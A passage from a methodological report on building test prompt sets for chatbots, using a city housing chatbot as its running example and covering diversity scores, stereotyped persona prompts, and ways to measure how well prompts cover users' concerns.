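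The effective sample size and the Vendi score are both effective numbers, but the Vendi score depends on how similar the prompts are, while the effective sample size depends, through r, on how the chatbot does on them. A chatbot trained on an outdated deposit law may fail 30 very different deposit questions for the same reason. So text diversity, which the tester can measure before the test, is only a rough guide to how much information the test will yield.

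### Which measures agree with people

Tevet and Berant made the first systematic comparison of diversity measures with human judgement. They asked crowd workers to write five different responses to the same text, then to pick one response and rephrase it five times. Both kinds of set vary in form, but only the first varies in content. Other workers rated the diversity of each set. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set, with 200 sets per task:

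| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People's ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

In a second test, a language model wrote the responses at different temperatures, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common. On all three tasks, distinct n-grams tracked the temperature more closely than people's judgments of diversity did. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form, so raising it may do little to vary the content of model-written prompts.

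Newer studies broadly support this ranking. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), n-gram measures were already near their maximum for sets that a language-model judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three people sorted batches of 20 creative texts into groups. An automatic measure, CDiv, correlated closely with the number of groups they found (rank correlation 0.92), but there were only ten batches.

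Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 11 people whether the two replies in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. The majority verdict had a correlation of 0.78 with embedding distance, 0.63 with a vocabulary-based measure and 0.28 with a compression-based one. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.94 for language models that were given a definition of a meaningful difference for the task, such as different creative elements for a riddle or different views for a request for advice. The study is small, with 15 pairs per type of task, but it suggests that testers should write down what counts as a difference before they measure it.

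### What carries over from replies to prompts

Two recent measures go beyond a single distance between texts. Both were designed for model replies and are described in terms of "novelty", but they compare texts with one another, which is diversity as this report uses the term.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, treat two replies as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this standard and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. A program takes a model's replies in turn and compares each with one random member of every existing class. The reply joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one. The score for k replies is the number of classes:

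distinct_k = |{c₁, …, c_k}|,

where cᵢ is the class of the i-th reply. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the classifier's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.60, below plain embedding distance.

Equivalence can apply to prompts too, but it needs a new definition. For a test of accuracy, two prompts could count as equivalent if the same answer, apart from names and figures, would be right for both. "Can I keep a dog here?" and "Can I keep my guide dog here?" would then belong to different classes because different rules apply, even though their embeddings are probably close. For a test of how well the chatbot handles dialect, differences in wording would have to count too.

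The sorting procedure is less suited to prompt sets, because NoveltyBench sorts about ten replies at a time and a prompt set may have hundreds of classes. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls 10% of different pairs equivalent, and its errors are independent. A new prompt that differs from all 20 existing classes would then have an 88% chance of being placed in one of them by mistake. For larger sets, it is safer to use embeddings to find likely matches and have a person or a stronger model judge only those.

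*GENIE* (2026) compares texts feature by feature. For stories, the features include plot, setting, perspective and style. A language model writes questions about each feature, answers them for every story, and judges how much the answers differ. A story's score on a feature is

G = average over the feature's questions of the average dissimilarity between this story's answer and the other stories' answers.

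To test the measure, its makers edited one feature of a story at a time, or merely paraphrased the story. The table gives the size of the resulting change for four measures (Cohen's d, roughly the change in units of standard deviation):

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Compression ratio | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
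| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Only GENIE responded to both edits but not to the paraphrase. The NoveltyBench classifier was at a disadvantage here because its training texts were much shorter. Embedding distance changed twice as much for a paraphrase as for a new plot, although *GENIE* calls that change negligible in absolute terms.

Nobody has validated GENIE outside creative writing, but a tester can easily adapt its method. For the housing chatbot, the questions might be "Who is asking?", "What has happened?", "What does the person want?" and "What kind of home is it?" A table of the answers would show if every asker were a tenant in a private flat, which a single score would hide. Short prompts leave many of these questions unanswered. GENIE drops unanswered questions from its scores, but a prompt tester should count them because they can reveal what the set is missing,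 such as any mention of a disability.

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) score the diversity of user requests separately for wording, sentence form and meaning, and also measure the variety of details such as cities or stock symbols. They argue that, without special effort, generated requests keep naming a few famous companies such as Apple. Similarly, a set of housing prompts could contain 200 different sentences about the same $900 deposit.

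### Random text

If diversity is measured only by how different the prompts are from one another, a set of gibberish might score highest. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala checked this with sentences whose words had been shuffled and with grammatical sentences that made no sense.

| Measure | Normal | Shuffled | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU, up to three words (%) | 79.5 | 96.8 | 81.0 |
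| Distinct-4 (%) | 93.0 | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 20.1 | 21.3 | 35.2 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 2.01 | 2.04 | 2.63 |

Shuffling pushed the wording-based measures close to their maximum but barely affected the embedding-based ones. Nonsense did the reverse. The objection therefore applies to both kinds of measure.

The usual reply is that diversity counts only among relevant prompts. Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score needs a separate measure of quality, *GENIE* discards incoherent stories before scoring, and Greenstein and colleagues filter out unrealistic requests. This answers the objection, but it also means that a diversity score is of little use until someone has decided what is relevant.

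*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) accounts for relevance by comparing a set of texts with a reference set. Fidelity depends on how far each group of texts in the set is from the nearest group in the reference. Diversity depends on how much further the texts would have to move to also match the proportion of texts in each reference group. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

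Suppose half of the city's old messages concern deposits and half concern pets, with a distance of 1 between the two topics. A set entirely about deposits has a fidelity of 1 but a diversity of 0.37. Gibberish at a distance of 2 from both topics has a fidelity of 0.02, but its diversity is 1 because it is equally far from both. Gibberish would look better on diversity alone, so a tester must read the two scores together.

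The choice of reference matters because prompts about grab rails will look irrelevant if they are compared with past messages to the city and few of those came from disabled tenants. It is better to ask whether a resident could plausibly send the prompt and whether the reply would be relevant to what the test is meant to find out. A resident could plausibly send "Write a poem about moving house", but the reply would not be relevant to the test.

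The most diverse set of relevant prompts is not always the best one. If half of residents' messages are about deposits, a set divided equally among eight topics will give an inaccurate estimate of the chatbot's average performance unless the tester weights the results by how common each topic is.

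## Stereotyped prompts: stock phrasing and stock images of people

A set of prompts can be varied as a whole even if all the prompts from one group of people are much alike. Those prompts may be stereotyped in phrasing, as when they all begin "As a wheelchair user, I would like to know ...", or in theme, as when every prompt from a wheelchair user is about ramps. Either can occur without the other. For example, fifty questions about ramps can all be worded differently.

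Stock themes can hide a serious fault. Suppose the housing chatbot answers every message that mentions a wheelchair with advice about ramps. If the wheelchair users in the test ask only about ramps, the chatbot will do well, and testers won't see the fault until one of those users asks about something else, such as a deposit.

### Stock phrasing

Language models easily fall into stock phrasing when they write as a particular kind of person. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions about recovering from opioid addiction as a patient, a carer or a practitioner. With simple instructions, 18% to 72% of the questions stated the role outright ("I am a patient ..."), depending on how much detail about the role the instructions included. The paper's own method, CoRUS, avoids this. It takes real questions from an online recovery forum and has a model rewrite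 each one for all three roles, drawing on summaries of real posts. A model judge rated 93% of these questions human-like, compared with 27% to 67% for the simpler methods.

CoRUS rewrites every question for every role, so it can't limit a role to a few themes. But it also gives patients and practitioners exactly the same themes, though real patients and practitioners probably ask about somewhat different ones.

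A stock voice can distort the results of a test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave people and simulated users the same tasks, such as returning an order, to complete with a customer-service chatbot. The simulated users were more polite than the people and asked more questions. They also represented some people better than others. The gap between the chatbot's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over six levels of task difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The chatbot also completed fewer tasks for the second group (39.4% against 50.6%).

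Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap ranged from 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English to 18.9 for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each of these younger groups had only about 40 people, so chance alone would produce differences of several points, and I would not rely on the exact order.

### A diverse set of stereotypes

General diversity measures miss stock themes because they compare texts without considering who is asking. Here are two invented sets of 160 prompts, each with 40 prompts from each of four groups:

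| Group | Stereotyped set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 40 about ramps | 10 about each of the four themes |
| Students | 40 about noise | 10 about each |
| Pensioners | 40 about heating | 10 about each |
| Recent immigrants | 40 about identity papers | 10 about each |

If two prompts count as identical when they share a theme and as unrelated otherwise, both sets have a Vendi score of 4. The scores differ only when the tester calculates them separately for each group. Every group then scores 1 in the stereotyped set and 4 in the mixed set.

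A high score within each group isn't the goal either. In the mixed set, students ask about ramps as often as wheelchair users do, but real students surely ask about them less. To find out how much and in what ways a group's prompts should vary, the tester has to compare them with what members of the group bring up themselves.

### Comparing a group's prompts with its own statements

Suppose the city has 50 model-written prompts attributed to wheelchair users, and 50 statements about housing from interviews with wheelchair users. Someone sorts all 100 by main theme without knowing which source each came from. The counts are invented:

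| Theme | Generated prompts | Interview statements | Difference in share | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps | 40 | 12 | +56 points | 2.54 | 5.2 |
| Broken lifts | 5 | 8 | −6 | −0.54 | −0.9 |
| Repairs | 2 | 11 | −18 | −1.91 | −2.4 |
| Rent and deposits | 2 | 12 | −20 | −2.03 | −2.6 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 7 | −12 | −2.08 | −1.9 |

Ramps make up 80% of the prompts and 24% of the statements, a difference of 56 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about ±16 points.

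The log-odds ratio compares odds instead. If a of n prompts and b of m statements concern a theme, then

log-odds ratio = ln[ a/(n − a) ] − ln[ b/(m − b) ].

For ramps, the odds are 40/10 = 4 among the prompts and 12/38 ≈ 0.32 among the statements. The first is 12.7 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 12.7 is 2.54. The standard error is

√( 1/a + 1/(n − a) + 1/b + 1/(m − b) ),

or 0.48 here. Dividing 2.54 by 0.48 gives z = 5.2. A z beyond ±1.96 would be unusual if the two sources really had the same share, although a tester who checks many themes should expect a few such values by chance.

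Log-odds are useful because differences in percentage points understate changes in rare themes. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the log-odds ratios are 1.65 and 0.16. If a theme has a count of zero, the log-odds ratio is undefined, so people usually add 0.5 to each of the four counts.

In this example, the generated prompts mention ramps far too often and repairs, rent and deposits too rarely. They may also mention discrimination too rarely, but the counts are too small to be sure. The tester should not delete every prompt about ramps, since wheelchair users mentioned ramps in 24% of their statements.

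The comparison depends on the quality of the interviews. An interviewer who asks about access will hear a lot about ramps, so the questions should be open-ended. Statements from the same person are not independent, so if the 50 statements come from ten people, the standard error above is too small.

### What models write when they speak for a group

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used log-odds in a similar way to find words that models associate with a group. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of each group than in descriptions of white people or men, whom English texts tend to treat as the default.

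They also compared the models' descriptions of Black and white people with descriptions that people wrote from the same instructions. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than people did. But the only words they used from the list of stereotypes about Black people were ones that seem positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", so a filter for insults would not flag these descriptions.

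Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied how a persona, meaning the kind of person a model imitates, can crowd out the subject. When GPT-4 wrote forum comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity. The researchers call such text a caricature if a classifier can tell it from comments by an unspecified person and it also exaggerates what is typical of the persona. To measure exaggeration, they draw an axis in embedding space from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculate

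exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s is the average similarity of the comments to this axis, s₀ is the same figure for comments on the topic by an unspecified person, and s₁ is the figure for comments by the persona on no particular topic. A score near 0 means that the comments are about the topic, and a score near 1 means that they are about little except the persona.

On the forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. Asking for a wheelchair user's question about a deduction for a scratched door will therefore probably produce less exaggeration than asking for one about housing. A low score does not rule out stereotypes, since comments by simulated women scored low but still contained gender stereotypes.

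The most relevant study for the housing chatbot may be *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers could then check whether a model's answers were closer to those of a group's members or to outsiders' imitations.

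Three personas stood out when the question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Each persona had 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity and four models. The model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' in 23 of them for a white person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The researchers suggest that models learn about these groups largely from what other people write about them, because online text rarely identifies its author's background. One model, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, brought the answer back to eyesight, writing that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

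The models' answers for a group also varied less than those of its members on nearly every measure. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve this, because its text became incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but differences remained. Identity labels may be unnecessary if the aim is only a wide range of answers, since random personas with details such as a cat named George produced the widest range in three of the four models.

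These were models from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions as people with given characteristics. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This is an extreme case. For the US questions, the median excess over real people was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and how it gave its answers. When the models gave single answers, the more capable model in each family exaggerated more than the less capable one, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

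A high η² can mean that the groups are too far apart or that the people within each group are too alike, so flattening alone could raise it. But the models also exaggerated the differences between groups, making the gaps two to four times as large as they are among real people.

Chen and colleagues also found that when the models gave a probability for each option, they could closely match the overall spread of US answers but still exaggerated the differences between groups. The stereotyped housing set likewise looked right overall but misrepresented the groups within it.

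None of these studies examined test prompts, so they don't show how often a model would choose ramps as the topic for a wheelchair user. But they do give testers good reason to compare the prompts with interviews. Judging whether the prompts sound right is a poor substitute. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites earlier work in which model-written personas seemed informative and consistent but often relied on stereotypes. *CoMPosT* also points out that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with.

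### How far data about real speakers helps

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiverseDialogue*, tried to make simulated speakers more realistic by basing each on a real person. They used 1,603 recorded video conversations between strangers in the United States. GPT-4o mini first held conversations without any description of the speaker. The researchers then gave it the age, gender, mood and topic of a real speaker, and told it to use informal language and at most two sentences per turn. For each feature, they calculated

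error = |human average − model average| / |human average|.

For topics, the averages are lists of numbers, and the error is the relative distance between them.

| Feature | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 67.39 | 1.43 | 98% |
| Gender, estimated from wording | 0.92 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Emotional language | 1.06 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Informal language | 0.86 | 0.52 | 40% |
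| Age, estimated from wording | 0.56 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Topic | 1.23 | 1.12 | 9% |

The 54% reduction that the researchers report is the mean of these six very different figures. Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The model's turns shrank from 455 words to 16, but the people averaged fewer than 7. For gender, the software scored each speaker as 1 (female) or −1 (male), and the human average was 0.89, so it classified about 94% of the human speakers as female. The model could therefore match the average by making nearly everyone sound female to the software.

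Topic improved least, and it is the feature most relevant to stock themes. The researchers had given the model only one short topic per conversation, which they suggest leaves room for improvement. But even if the simulated topics matched the real ones perfectly on average, the simulated members of each group might not raise the topics that its real members do.

### When a test needs stereotyped prompts

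A tester might object that only stereotyped prompts can show whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes. Leidinger and Rogers (2024) did something close to this in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* They combined 12 openings, such as "Why are" and "How should", with the names of more than 170 groups, and had seven open chat models complete the resulting phrases. The method comes from studies of search engines, whose autocomplete suggestions sometimes finished such queries with insults.

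Stock phrasing is useful in these prompts because every group gets the same 12 openings, so differences in wording cannot explain why a model treats one group worse than another. But the prompts don't supply a stock theme. For example, "Why are older women" presupposes that older women have something in common, but the model has to say what it is.

The results depended heavily on whether each prompt was wrapped in the usual hidden chat markers. With the markers and no added safety instructions, one model (Falcon) gave 162 toxic replies and the other six gave between 0 and 12 each. Without the markers, those six gave between 106 and 155 each. The results without markers are relevant to a product that uses the model for autocomplete, but they would be misleading for a chatbot whose users' messages always arrive with the markers.

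Stereotyped prompts are valid for testing how a chatbot responds to a stereotype or to an invitation to produce one. A landlord might well ask the housing chatbot, "Why do tenants with vouchers always wreck the place?", and the city should know whether the chatbot agrees. The tester should use the same wording for every group, format the prompts like real messages, and report the results separately from the chatbot's general score. These prompts are not a valid sample of what voucher holders ask or a valid measure of how well the chatbot serves them.

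Contrived tests of bias do not reliably show which model will be least biased in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three contrived tests of gender bias, such as asking whom a pronoun refers to, with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three contrived tests. On the realistic tasks, each scored on three measures of bias, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. Results from the realistic tasks also did not agree well with one another, so a tester should choose tasks close to the chatbot's actual use. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and only stereotypes about gender and occupation.

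A tester can also look for stereotyping with a prompt that contains no stereotype, such as "I use a wheelchair. How much notice must my landlord give before a rent increase?" The wheelchair has no bearing on the answer, so if the reply discusses ramps, the stereotype came from the chatbot.

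## Coverage: whose concerns the prompts test, and how to count them

The housing example came with a ready-made list of eight concerns. A real city would have to collect them from residents who describe their problems in their own words, disagree about what matters and often don't answer surveys.

### Gathering concerns

| Source | Good for finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and old messages | Faults that users have already met | People who gave up or never used the service |
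| Public posts | Common worries in users' own words | People who don't post, and problems too private to post about |
| Surveys | How many people share a concern | Anything the questions don't invite |
| Interviews and workshops | The circumstances that make a bad answer harmful | Groups that nobody recruited |
| Laws and policies | Duties that hold even if nobody complains | Harms that no rule mentions |

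Public posts can supply many concerns with little effort. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) collected about 2.5 million posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. They trained a classifier on 1,200 hand-labelled posts, and it picked out 30,240 posts about security or privacy. Two of the researchers read samples of these and noted each new concern until further posts added none, after 440 posts. GPT-4o then sorted all 30,240 posts into the resulting themes, and a post could have more than one. The data that companies collect came up in 43.7% of the posts, security flaws in 28.9% and what companies do with the data in 22.5%. Transparency, legal compliance and data retention each came up in about 10%.

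These percentages show how often people on one forum raised a concern, which may have little to do with how much harm the problem could cause. Some of the concerns were also mistaken. For example, some users believed that ChatGPT read their GPS location without permission, and the researchers found no support for this. A tester can still use such a belief by asking the chatbot whether it knows where the user is and checking that the reply is accurate. Prompts cannot test some other concerns, such as whether a company deletes old conversations. The tester should list those separately, so that nobody assumes the prompts cover every concern.

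Short posts often leave out the circumstances that made a reply harmful. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 283 people with lived experience in mental health to describe how a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 usable accounts, they drew up lists of 19 harmful chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts, which they checked in workshops with seven people who had similar experience. In one account, a chatbot suggested a potentially harmful diet plan to someone with an eating disorder. A request for a diet plan would test for this only if the prompt gave some sign of the disorder. The 19 behaviours and 15 contexts make 285 combinations, almost as many as the 290 accounts, so the survey is too small to show which are common.

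Schwartz and colleagues also recommend drawing on field tests with ordinary users and on red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail.

### Turning an answer into a test

A testable concern names a situation and what the chatbot should do in it. Suppose a tenant tells an interviewer, "They sent me a form for the grab rail, but my landlord won't sign it and now I'm stuck." The summary "adaptations" would be too broad to test. A testable version is "If a landlord refuses to sign an adaptation request, the chatbot explains how the tenant can appeal." Two people who read the same reply should usually agree on whether it does this.

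In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) turned a survey into a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people. They asked 295 people from that community which stereotypes had harmed them, read all the free-text answers and condensed them into 182 short phrases, such as "are sinful". They combined these with 11 template sentences, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and terms for nine identity groups. They paired each sentence with the same claim about straight or cisgender people, which made 45,540 pairs. These pairs test only 182 harms, and adding more names or templates would not raise that number. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences in each pair, rather than sending messages to a chatbot, but testers can turn survey answers into chatbot prompts in the same way.

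Reading hundreds of accounts of abuse is slow and distressing, so Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tried giving the work to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked the model to extract exactly as many stereotypes from each survey answer as a person had found, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. For the WinoQueer survey, 38% of the extracted phrases were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical corrections. But 31% expressed something that was not in the answer, and 6% reversed its meaning. For example, after lesbians reported that people had catcalled them, the model's output led to the sentence "Lesbians catcall others". Reversals made up 29% of the extractions for lesbians, but the published percentages fit a total of only 17 extractions, so the true rate is very uncertain.

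Many of the invented phrases were stereotypes such as "are promiscuous", much like the caricatures that models produce when they speak for a group. The resulting test was also a poor substitute for the original. Across 20 models, scores on one version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the other (R² = 0.14). For a similar pair of tests for antisemitism, based on a survey of 203 Jewish people, the figure was 73%.

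GPT-3.5 therefore could not reliably summarise a community survey, which is easier than replacing one. Newer models probably misread fewer answers. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 new posts and found them 98.5% accurate, although sorting posts into themes that people have already defined is easier than extracting new ones. People would still have to answer the survey even if a model never misread an answer.

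### Counting the concerns that prompts cover

A prompt is valid for a concern if the reply can show whether the chatbot does what the concern asks. "Thanks for your help with my grab rail!" mentions an adaptation, but the reply would reveal nothing about how the chatbot handles one. If a list has m concerns, the simplest measure is

coverage at k = (number of concerns with at least k valid prompts) / m.

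The choice of k matters because a single prompt can easily miss a fault. If the chatbot fails on a share p of messages about a concern, the chance that k independent prompts produce at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 20%, the chance is 20% with one prompt and 89% with ten. Rewordings of the same situation should count as one prompt towards k.

A tester can also give each concern a weight w, such as its severity or the number of people it affects:

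weighted coverage = (sum of w over concerns with at least k valid prompts) / (sum of w over all concerns).

Finally, coverage for the worst-served group is the lowest coverage that any group's concerns receive. Here are invented figures for the 200 housing prompts:

| Concern | Group | Valid prompts | Messages per 1,000 | Severity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Tenants | 70 | 400 | 3 |
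| Eviction deadlines | Tenants | 40 | 150 | 9 |
| Adaptations | Disabled tenants | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| Assistance animals | Disabled tenants | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| Rent increases | Landlords | 35 | 200 | 3 |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords | 24 | 100 | 7 |
| Shelter referral forms | Caseworkers | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| Same-day emergencies | Caseworkers | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The same set then gets very different results:

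| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| At k = 1 | 7 of 8, or 88% |
| At k = 10 | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| At k = 10, weighted by messages | 95% |
| At k = 10, weighted by severity | 74% |
| At k = 10, worst-served group | 0% |

Disabled tenants send few messages, possibly because the chatbot has been no use to them, so weighting by messages makes coverage look best. The table also makes the groups look more separate than they are, since disabled tenants have deposits too. A fuller version would list deposits under both groups of tenants and count the prompts that fit each.

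An average score can hide the result for one group in the same way. The WinoQueer score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 is ideal. GPT-2 medium scored 56, the best overall result of the 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested. But it scored 97 on sentences about asexual people and 27 on sentences about transgender people, and these errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The researchers could see this only because their prompts covered each group separately.

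Weights depend heavily on who sets them. *Welzijn.AI* (Van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes the design of a chatbot that asks elderly people about their well-being. In one session, two people representing informal carers, one representing professional carers and one representing developers each divided imaginary dollars among 18 requirements, such as safe data storage. Only four requirements got money from everyone, and the two representing informal carers disagreed about how much it matters to ask users periodically for consent. No elderly person took part, although a separate panel of 20 elderly people assessed the design. Averaging such weights conceals the disagreement, so it is more informative to calculate coverage separately with each group's weights and publish all the results.

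### Covering pairs of conditions

A chatbot may answer deposit questions well and Spanish messages well, yet fail on deposit questions in Spanish. Software testers look for such faults by counting combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of values that appear in a set. For pairs,

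pair coverage = (valid pairs of values that appear in at least one prompt) / (all valid pairs of values).

Suppose the city describes every prompt by six factors: topic, speaker, type of home, language, urgency and writing style. Six factors form 15 pairs. If each factor has four possible values, each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 value pairs in all. Each prompt contains 15 of them, so covering all 240 takes at least 16 prompts, and in practice a few more. Covering every combination of all six factors would take 4⁶ = 4,096 prompts. The tester would leave out impossible pairs, such as a homeowner facing a rent increase.

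According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), testing pairs and other small combinations works well for software because most failures involve only a few interacting parameters. But *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites NIST findings that some failures need combinations of four to six parameters, and chatbots may not follow the same pattern as software. Covering all triples in the housing example would take at least 64 prompts, which is still manageable.

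*M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, notes that the choice of factors also determines what coverage guarantees. If disability is not one of the city's six factors, a set can cover all 240 pairs without including a disabled tenant. The same applies to coarser grids, such as the grid of concepts and regions used in AART, a prompt-writing method.

### Matching prompts to concerns

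A tester who writes each prompt for a particular concern knows which one it is meant to test, though a second person should check that it does. Prompts from message logs or existing benchmarks need labels, which often come from a language model. If t of the N prompts really test a concern, and the labeller finds a share r of them but also wrongly labels a share f of the others, the expected count is

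r × t + f × (N − t).

For a neglected concern, most of this count may come from the second term. Suppose none of the 200 housing prompts is about assistance animals, but the model has a 1% chance of wrongly giving each one that label. The expected count is two, and there is an 87% chance of at least one false label. The concern will therefore probably look covered at k = 1. Missed labels have the opposite effect. If a concern has 12 valid prompts and the model has a 76% chance of finding each one, there is a 58% chance that it will count fewer than ten.

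A person should therefore read every prompt that the model assigned to a rarely tested concern, and a random sample of the rest to check for any the model missed. This takes little time for 200 prompts.

### Using instructions and laws as lists

Some lists of what to test exist before anyone interviews a resident. For example, developers usually give a chatbot standing instructions, and a tester can check whether the prompts test each one. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from such instructions and write tests for each rule and its opposite. If the housing chatbot had the rule "Always name the law behind a deadline", the opposite would be to give deadlines without naming the law, which might lead to the test prompt "Just the date please, no legal stuff."

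The researchers tried the tool on 22 sets of instructions and four models. Tests based on the opposites of the rules made every model break its instructions more often than tests based on the original rules. On average, 89% of the extracted rules were in the instructions. Sharma and colleagues argue that the tests are exhaustive if the list of rules is, but even then they would cover only what the developer wrote down. If the instructions never mention grab rails, the tests can cover every rule without asking about one. The method also checks whether a reply follows the instructions, not whether it is correct, so a well-formatted reply with the wrong deadline could pass.

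*Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents* (2024) measures how much of a chatbot's design the tests cover. This works for a booking assistant whose developers have laid out the dialogue explicitly, but a chatbot that writes its replies with a language model generally has no such layout.

Some evidence suggests that counting the requirements that tests cover helps testers find faults. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) study programs that language models write from a description, and measure the share of the description's requirements that the tests cover. To decide whether a test covers a requirement, they increase the weight a language model gives to that requirement and check whether the model then scores the test as a better fit for the description.

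One experiment started with programs whose faults a first set of tests had missed, and had GPT-4.1 nano write more tests. In one condition, the model received the requirements that lacked tests, and in the other, it received the lines of the program that had not yet run.

| Benchmark | Faults | Found using untested requirements | Found using lines not yet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 43 (49%) | 16 (18%) |
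| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 39 (57%) | 16 (24%) |

This makes sense because a program that ignores a requirement has no lines for it, so running every line can't reveal the omission. But these were short Python problems with the requirements written out in full, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to chatbots. Higher coverage also doesn't always mean that tests find more faults. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests can activate more of a neural network's neurons without finding defects more effectively, so it judges tests by the failures they expose.

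Laws and company policies can also supply a list of risks to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines the benchmark AIR 2024, whose list draws on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. AIR 2024's makers compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of the risk categories. The omissions included discrimination based on protected characteristics.

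Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared six public benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that developers should assess. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 194,955 questions. More than 100,000 received the label for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, but none received the labels for evading human oversight or self-replication. The researchers mostly report each category's share of the questions, but their counts also give coverage as defined here:

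| Minimum number of questions (k) | Categories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| 10 | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| 100 | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 of 22 | 27% |

The labels are a weak point. Prandi and colleagues checked the model's labels against experts' labels on 597 questions. For capabilities, 78% of the model's labels matched the experts', and the model found 76% of the experts' labels. For tendencies, the figures were 85% and 83%. But only 17 questions in the collection were labelled for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the sample of 597 probably contained none of them. The check therefore shows little about how reliable the labels are for the rarest categories, where errors matter most.

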